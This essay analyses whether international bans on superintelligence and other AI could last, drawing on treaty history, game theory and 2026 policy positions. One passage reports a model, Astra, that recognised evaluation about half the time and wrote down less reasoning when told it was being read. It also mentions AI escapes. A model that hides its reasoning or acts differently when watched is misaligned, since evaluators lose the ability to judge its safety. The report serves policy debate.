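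These exits are a worse sign for a ban on autonomous weapons than Syria's cheating, because the five countries are democracies that left openly after deciding that the mine ban was too dangerous to keep once a hostile neighbour had invaded another country. Antipersonnel mines are also unusually similar to the autonomous weapons that the Red Cross wants to ban. The treaty defines an antipersonnel mine as one that the "presence, proximity or contact of a person" sets off, and those autonomous weapons are triggered in the same way. A government that wants mines along its border may well want drones that can do the same job.

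### Genes, ozone and missile defences

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One such experiment was putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. The moratorium had no legal force and nobody enforced it, but there are no known violations. Few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders mostly knew one another.

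The moratorium was short. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the experiments could resume under safety precautions that matched the risk, though a few remained off limits. The US government turned this approach into guidelines for federally funded research in 1976. When the physician Martin Cline ignored them in 1980 by treating two patients abroad with recombinant DNA, he lost research grants. The moratorium is a good precedent for a pause with a definite purpose, but it is little evidence of whether scientists would stop for decades, or after investors had built an industry on the work.

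The Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted in 1987, applied to an existing industry. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, many of which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The protocol penalized countries that stayed out by barring members from importing CFCs from them from 1990 and exporting CFCs to them from 1993. Poorer countries got more time and, later, money to switch to substitutes. Every UN member eventually joined.

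Members report their own production, but scientists can check the total by measuring the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Measurements in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal production, and emissions fell again. The draft superintelligence agreement would restrict trade in AI chips in a similar way. But trained models can be sent across borders over the internet, and there is no equivalent of air measurements for checking how much forbidden training has taken place worldwide.

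The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to very small missile defences. Each feared that a rival with good defences might risk a nuclear attack, and that both sides would have to build more missiles in response. They used satellites to check each other's compliance. In 1983, American satellites found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that the treaty prohibited. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

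The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended because the United States no longer wanted it. President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the country would leave, saying that the treaty prevented it from developing defences against terrorists and "rogue states". The withdrawal was legal and took effect six months later. Russia responded by abandoning START II, an agreement to reduce nuclear weapons, although the two countries had just signed a looser one. The treaty lasted thirty years, which is fairly long for an arms treaty, but a ban on superintelligence might have to last longer.

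### What makes a ban last?

Scharre and Lamberth separate the question of whether states want a ban from the question of whether they can make it work. They draw on two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both found a weapon's usefulness to be the most important factor. Six conditions stand out from their work and from the cases above:

- The forbidden thing has little value. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas, but the countries that have them keep them because they are so much more effective.
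- Something else can do the job, as dazzlers and new refrigerants did.
- The line is simple. "No gas" is easier to follow than the rules of the 1930s that let submarines attack merchant ships only after giving a warning. A submarine that surfaced to give one was easy to ram or shoot, and the rules broke down soon after the Second World War began.
- Few countries can make it. Two rivals could keep the missile treaty going until the United States started to worry about North Korea and Iran.
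- Others can see whether a country complies, through inspectors or by their own means.
- Every party fears what will happen if the ban collapses. Nazi Germany murdered people with gas on an enormous scale, but did not use it against armies that could reply in kind.

Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter very little, according to Scharre and Lamberth. States have broken binding treaties in wartime and kept to informal understandings, such as an arrangement among a group of countries to restrict exports that could help others make chemical or biological weapons. This matters for campaigners who concentrate on getting binding rules. Still, an inspectorate or a system of trade bans like Montreal's would be hard to set up without a treaty.

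The conditions are a rough guide, because scholars worked them out after they knew the results. Once armies have given up a weapon, it is easy to call it useless. But poison gas, for example, has military value, since even the threat of it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks. The lists of conditions also share sources. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) likewise says that arms control works better with clear lines, but it cites Watts, Crootof and Scharre, so it is not independent confirmation.

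### Picking the cases that suit

Both sides can find support in history by citing it selectively. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, published in early 2026, the British peer Philip Hunt cites a landmark nuclear treaty of the 1980s, the chemical weapons convention and Britain's part in the landmine treaty. He concedes that some such agreements are imperfect, but does not mention that the nuclear treaty, presumably the one on intermediate-range missiles, collapsed in 2019 after Russian violations, or that five European countries were abandoning the landmine treaty.

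Opponents of a ban could reply that two popes banned the use of crossbows against Christians, in 1097 and 1139, yet crossbows were in widespread use within decades. Supporters could cite Japan, whose rulers brought all gunsmiths under government control in the early 1600s and kept the country almost free of new firearms for 250 years. We can learn little about AI from either example. Japan's rulers faced no foreign enemy with better guns until 1853, and the policy ended soon after one arrived.

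A list of treaties also omits the weapons that governments never managed to restrict, which are the majority, so the share of past treaties that worked overstates the prospects for a new proposal. Some apparent successes may also be undiscovered failures. A survey written in 1985 could easily have counted the biological convention as a success, although one of the two superpowers ignored it for years. Scharre and Lamberth still rate it as generally successful, with some exceptions.

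### How do the proposed AI limits compare?

The ratings below are judgements, and people who know the subject well could reasonably change several of them.

| Condition | Autonomous weapons | Self-replicating AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little value | Poor: armies want them, especially where jamming is common | Fairly good: few honest uses, but some value in cyberattacks | Poor: the hoped-for military and commercial gains are enormous |
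| Substitutes | Mixed: piloted drones, if the link holds | Good: ordinary software can start approved copies | Mixed: existing models offer many of the benefits, but not dominance |
| Simple line | Mixed: "no targeting people" is fairly clear, "meaningful control" is not | Mixed: copying is clear, authorisation is not | Poor: a compute limit is clear but soon out of date |
| Few producers | Poor: the parts are cheap and common | Poor: anyone can download a suitable model | Good for now: few companies and few chip factories |
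| Workable checks | Poor before an attack, mixed afterwards | Mixed before release, poor afterwards | Mixed: good for huge training runs, poor for small ones |
| Shared fear | Mixed: many governments, but not the main military powers | Mixed: many experts, little pressure from governments | Mixed: many scientists, but few governments want a ban |

One bad rating can make a ban fail, so adding up the columns would be a mistake. Self-replicating AI has the best ratings on value and substitutes, so governments might agree fairly easily that nobody should release it. But a ban would probably resemble the Biological Weapons Convention, with wide support but little ability to detect violations.

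Superintelligence has more in common with nuclear weapons than with blinding lasers. It could be immensely valuable to whoever controlled it, so a ban would have to rely on the small number of producers and on control of a scarce physical input, advanced chips, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with uranium and plutonium. This approach becomes less effective as algorithms improve and more countries learn to make the chips.

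For autonomous weapons, a narrow ban on targeting people has better prospects than a general one, although the withdrawals from the landmine treaty show that even a narrow ban could lose members in a crisis. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that governments that feared swarms of small drones hunting people could also draw a clear line by banning *all* small armed drones, whatever their software, because outsiders can see a drone but not its program. This would solve much of the verification problem, but both sides in Ukraine now depend on these drones, so they seem even less likely to agree to it.

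### Where the comparisons break down

Destroying a stockpile of mines gives other countries time even if the owner later leaves the treaty. Finland destroyed its mines after joining in 2012. Its withdrawal took effect in January 2026, but it expects to sign contracts for new mines only by the end of 2027 and start production in 2028, according to Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million*. A software update or a hidden copy of a model's weights could undo a promise about AI in a day. Only limits on chips and data centres would cause a delay similar to Finland's two years.

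AI also differs in its commercial value. Hardly anyone outside the armed forces lost money when governments banned blinding lasers, and the companies that made CFCs could sell the replacements. AI companies have invested enormous sums because they expect more capable models, which their customers also want. Even a ban on superintelligence that left current models alone would destroy much of the value investors expect from future ones.

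AI also develops faster than the problems that earlier treaties addressed. Finke points out that governments first signed an ozone convention that required research but no cuts, then added the cuts later. They had time to do this because the damage grew slowly. An AI agreement that began with two years of research might impose restrictions too late, so Finke proposes setting limits first.

The most important difference is how many violations the world can survive. It survived the Soviet biological programme, and has so far survived North Korea's bombs, because neither government wanted to use its weapons if that meant its own destruction. Limiting nuclear weapons to nine countries instead of 30 can count as a success, but a ban on superintelligence would have failed completely if nine developers built it. If the people who fear extinction are right, even one developer could cause it.

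That same danger could make a ban on superintelligence easier to keep than the older bans in one respect. Armies laid mines against their enemies, and Soviet officials expected their weapons to kill other people. A government that believed it could not control a superintelligence would have a selfish reason not to build one, whatever its rivals did. It would lose that reason once its scientists said they could control the system, even if they were wrong.

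## Would a ban be safer than the alternatives, and would the leading powers accept one?

A ban on superintelligence would probably be safer than a managed slowdown if the United States and China both obeyed it and each could check that the other did. A ban that only careful developers obeyed could be worse than none, because it would leave development to the less careful ones. Neither government has offered to accept a ban. The US administration rejects global controls on AI, while China calls for human control and international cooperation but has not proposed stopping any AI development. Their only specific written commitments to each other are to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for incidents.

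### Four positions

Campaigners for a ban think a slowdown only postpones the disaster. Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI, the group that wrote the British bill. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he says slowing development would do nothing to reduce the threat of extinction. He wants a coalition of strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and stop anyone else from building it. They would start with bilateral agreements and back them with "credible deterrence" and the West's control over advanced chips. He says this would not need a global regulator.

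The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organised the 2025 statement against superintelligence, wants to combine a ban with licensing. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, its president, Anthony Aguirre (2026), asks every country to halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement. He also wants companies to need a licence before development and another before release, executives to face criminal liability if their systems cause significant harm, and markets to be closed to companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A company could still build a powerful system if it could guarantee that the system was safe and controllable.

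Many AI company employees would prefer to slow down under set conditions. In July 2026, employees published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories want the tools to be ready in case a slowdown becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026), but they did not ask for a pause.

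Amodei called for an actual slowdown on 12 September. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg kept his distance. On 30 November, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei outlined a law with five parts:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
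- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- outside evaluators inside the companies, with nearly the same access as employees
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successor
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it goes further

In passages quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not develop AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The company has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

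Amodei's safety thresholds could stop a project as completely as a moratorium would, so his position differs from a ban mainly in the burden of proof. Supporters of a ban want work to stop until someone shows that it is safe, while he wants it to continue unless an assessment, test or threshold shows that it is unsafe.

Other governments have concentrated on common standards. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the presidents and prime ministers in the Finnish and Norwegian initiative ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The original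 22 signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France.

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these is a ban, although a strict rule on human oversight could become one.

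The Trump administration rejects global controls on AI. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that there was no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structures", according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. He wants each country to regulate for its own people. In February he argued against global governance because bureaucracy and centralised control would keep people from adopting AI and benefiting from it, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. The administration does accept some oversight. Kratsios said it works with companies on testing new capabilities and has clarified which existing laws apply to harmful uses, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*.

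| Position | May a company build superintelligence? | What would stop a dangerous project? | Who acts first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit now | No, or only with proof that it is safe | The ban itself | A coalition of willing countries |
| Slow down under conditions | Yes, if it passes each check | A failed test, a missed threshold or a waiting period | American legislators |
| Common standards | Undecided | Nothing yet, though crossing a threshold would trigger a meeting | UN or G20 members |
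| No global controls | Yes | National law enforcement | Each government alone |

### Does a ban reward whoever breaks it?

Opponents of a ban most often object that it would help violators. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones secretly continued, China would get superintelligence first. A Fudan University analysis of one proposal for a pause notes that a single laboratory that stopped would fall behind its competitors without making the world much safer. The proposal would therefore need laboratories in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together.

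The strength of this objection depends on what a country would gain by racing alone. Suppose two countries each choose between restraint and racing. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they take on more danger and neither gains a lasting lead. A country that holds back while the other races gets 0. People disagree about the payoff for the country that races alone.

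| What your country does | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Races, if winning alone is a great prize | 4 | 1 |
| Races, if winning alone is dangerous for the winner too | 2 | 1 |

If racing alone is worth 4, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. A country that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races too. Each government will therefore race even if it is certain that the other will comply. Both end up with 1, although both would prefer 3.

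If racing alone yields 2, they are in a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Let p be the probability that the rival complies. Restraint then yields 3p on average, and racing yields 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. Restraint is better when 3p > 1 + p, which means when p is above 50 percent. For example, restraint yields 2.1 and racing 1.7 when p is 70 percent, compared with 0.9 and 1.3 when p is 30 percent.

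Verification raises p, which can be enough in the stag hunt. Inspections that lift each side's confidence from 30 to 70 percent give both a reason to stop racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing still has the higher payoff when p is 100 percent, so even with perfect inspections the countries would also need a penalty. A guaranteed loss of 2 for racing against a country that holds back would reduce the payoff from 4 to 2 and turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the loss would have to be 4. Penalties of that size are hard to impose on a great power, as the problems with sanctions and sabotage show.

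Much of the argument over a ban is therefore about which game matches reality. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins, superintelligence wins", which implies a payoff of 4 or more. Miotti thinks superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every nation, presumably including the one that built it, which implies 2 or much less. Nobody can observe which view is right until someone builds such a system. The escapes of summer 2026 are some evidence for Miotti's view, because developers lost control of much weaker systems, but better engineering might prevent similar failures.

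In an earlier essay, Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. He now thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Trump has put the American lead at a year to a year and a half. A 90-day wait would use up about a quarter of a one-year lead, so the country could wait once or twice but not indefinitely. The lead may also be less secure than it looks. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from American companies.

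If one government sees a great prize in winning, restraint can fail on both sides. If Washington races whatever Beijing does, Beijing gets a payoff of 0 by holding back and 1 by racing, so it will race too, even if it believes that winning is dangerous.

The real race also has more than two players. If five rivals decide independently and each has an 85 percent chance of complying, the chance that all five comply is only 44 percent, too low for restraint to be the better choice in the stag hunt. But unlike players in the simple game, governments can choose more than once. They could pause for a few weeks, check on each other and then extend the pause. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a country may hold back because cheating now would end its rival's restraint later, so verification becomes useful there too. This works only if no country can win the race between two checks.

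Distrust alone does not rule out an agreement. A writer on the blog Continuations points out that the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other either. Their missile treaty still lasted thirty years. But a small AI training run is much easier to hide than a large radar.

### What else could a ban cost?

A ban would delay benefits as well as dangers. Amodei told the Security Council about a molecular machine, newly announced by Anthropic, that might provide a way to edit genes for therapy. If a stronger model could find a cure ten years earlier, some patients would die because of a ten-year moratorium.

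Luisa Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, replies that people could keep using today's models, which could already transform science and medicine. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* makes the same case about "AI 2040: Plan A", a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause frontier research together for a couple of years. Current models could support years of growth as companies build more data centres and find new uses. This is a good answer for a two-year pause but a weaker one for a moratorium of several decades, because the easier discoveries would run out. Whether the longer wait is justified depends largely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. If the chance is one in ten, giving up a decade of medical progress looks reasonable, but if it is one in a hundred thousand, it probably does not.

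A more political worry is that whoever polices a ban becomes too powerful. Dean Ball, who helped to draft the Trump administration's AI plan, calls even a licensing system "too deep a concentration of power over too fundamental and diffuse a technology" in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He expects AI companies and their opponents to put political pressure on the licensing body. He still favours some oversight, but wants private organisations to do much of the checking of safety claims. Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down*, fears that state control will put frontier AI in the hands of spies or "capricious political appointees" and that such power will become entrenched.

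A ban on superintelligence would need more policing, including chip registers and inspections, than a licensing system would. Supporters of a ban can reply that an open race also concentrates power, since the winner might be a single company or government that nobody could restrain. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, listed concentration of power as one of three major threats, alongside misuse and loss of control. The supporters' argument holds only if the ban also covers armed forces and intelligence agencies. A law that stopped companies but exempted defence would give the state a monopoly on the most dangerous systems, which is close to what Leicht fears.

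Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants to spread power by making more AI open-source. That would weaken the position of the largest companies but also make a ban on self-replication harder to enforce.

A weak ban could also make people feel safer than they are. Voters might stop paying attention once a law had passed, while companies renamed their projects and carried on. The Soviet biological weapons programme grew to its full size after governments had agreed to outlaw such weapons. Supporters can reply that even an imperfect law gives whistleblowers violations to report and legislators a text to amend. This is usually right within a country, but an imperfect agreement between countries is riskier because those that comply give something up while those that cheat do not. A treaty could reduce that risk by making its limits lapse if mutual inspections stopped.

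### What is wrong with the alternatives?

The main trouble with a conditional slowdown is that it depends on tests that may not work. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra model recognised that evaluators were testing it about half the time. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning. The evaluators told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A government with the power to block the model might have decided differently, but it would have had the same inconclusive evidence.

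Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, draw a harsher conclusion in an essay quoted by Common Dreams. Because nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, they expect case-by-case approval to produce "safety-washing", in which companies continue as before with official endorsement. A cap on training compute avoids this problem because officials can enforce it without judging how a model behaves. But most of the proposed bans would also need capability tests, so the criticism applies to them too.

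The proposed waits may also be too short. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks nothing in Amodei's plan would keep progress from accelerating dramatically. Mowshowitz supports the plan's main elements but doubts they would bind companies in practice, because a company could write risk reports that satisfy the law but reveal little. He adds that the evaluators now inside the companies lack some of the access the companies promised, partly because it would expose trade secrets. He also sees no explanation of how Amodei would learn that safe development was impossible, the one discovery Amodei says would make Anthropic stop.

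Anthropic's lobbying is another reason for doubt. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI says the company has promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft that would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophe was imminent. Amodei now says he will make stronger legislation one of his top priorities and wants states to stay free to go further in most areas. The company's lobbying in the new Congress will show whether it acts on those commitments.

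AI companies have a good reason to ask for a law instead of slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that stopped first would lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. A government can change those incentives by punishing companies that keep racing, but countries have no government above them to do the same. Competition among American companies is therefore a much easier problem to solve than international competition.

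Common standards are easier to agree on because they commit nobody to stopping, which is also their main weakness. Under the Finnish and Norwegian proposal, the new institution would bring states together when a model crossed a capability threshold, so the model would already exist. Aguirre welcomes the leaders' calls but thinks the situation is too urgent for calls alone. Work on standards could still help people who want a ban, because a ban would need agreed measurements and a body that can verify them. But governments might spend years on the measurements and never set a limit.

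Rejecting global controls leaves each country exposed to what the others build. Kenya can pass its own laws on superintelligence, but it cannot inspect a laboratory in California or Shanghai. In September Guterres warned against a "race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. Two governments can agree on limits and inspect each other without creating the slow, overreaching world regulator that the administration reasonably fears.

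### What did the powers tell the Security Council?

France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired a high-level Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. The council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, but the July attack on Hugging Face had since made loss of control a practical matter. A European diplomat told reporters before the meeting that the central concern was whether algorithms reacting to one another could one day start a war, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*.

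The company chiefs asked for more international rules than the American government wanted. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. He wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and quick reports of incidents. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei proposed three areas for cooperation:

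- narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
- ways for states to assess frontier models and verify commitments
- common tests for misuse and loss of control, with a notification system for incidents that affect global security

Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and international agreements on making AI safe by design. Delangue wanted companies to respond to an incident by sharing the full records of what their agents did.

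The governments' speeches were more general. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and that Barrot called for an international framework. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Kratsios would limit cooperation mainly to sharing best practices. The United States and China can each veto a binding council decision, so the speeches matter mostly as evidence of what those two countries might accept, and neither asked for a ban.

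### What have Trump and Xi put in writing?

President Xi Jinping visited Washington the same week, and the two governments published separate lists of what they had agreed. China's list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has the same two items but calls the technology "super intelligence".

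Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI is "always under human control". Trump, however, wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After the summit, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

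Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese government opposed Washington's new rule on remote access to advanced chips, issued three days earlier. Xi asked for more coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese summary of the talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports.

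A day later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned such an agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither government has explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each target, or only that an officer switched the weapon on.

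| Subject | Form | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, September | Written, in both governments' lists | Exchanging views |
| Channel for AI incidents, September | Written, in both governments' lists | Setting up a channel, with no published duty to report |
| AI "always under human control", September and November | Xi's remarks | Nothing specific |
| More cooperation on AI, November | Written, in the Chinese summary | Nothing specific |
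| Humans in military decisions that use AI, November | Bessent's television remark | Nothing that others can check |

Even the written items are political promises rather than treaty obligations. They are still worth having, because a channel that both sides use quickly could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. But the channel would do little to help verify a ban, because each government would choose what to report.

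### What might they accept?

China's stated position leaves more room for international limits than the American one. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to oversight within a UN framework, and Semafor mentions China's plan for a global AI cooperation organisation. China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, according to Asia Times (2026), so it has a diplomatic interest in appearing cooperative while Washington refuses. None of this shows whether Beijing would let foreign inspectors into its data centres. A serious American offer would test that, but Trump has not made one.

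American policy could change, though probably not soon. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that 67 percent think AI is advancing too quickly. Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Approving a treaty also takes two-thirds of the Senate, and only a president can negotiate one. Trump has about two years left in office and calls the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". His vice president, J.D. Vance, sounded less certain. Miotti quotes him telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

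A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons is the hard limit both governments could most easily accept. They have renounced such weapons, would not lose a commercial product, and have reason to fear what a terrorist group could do with a capable model. Inspectors would find the ban very hard to enforce, but it would at least give the governments a rule to discuss in their new dialogue.
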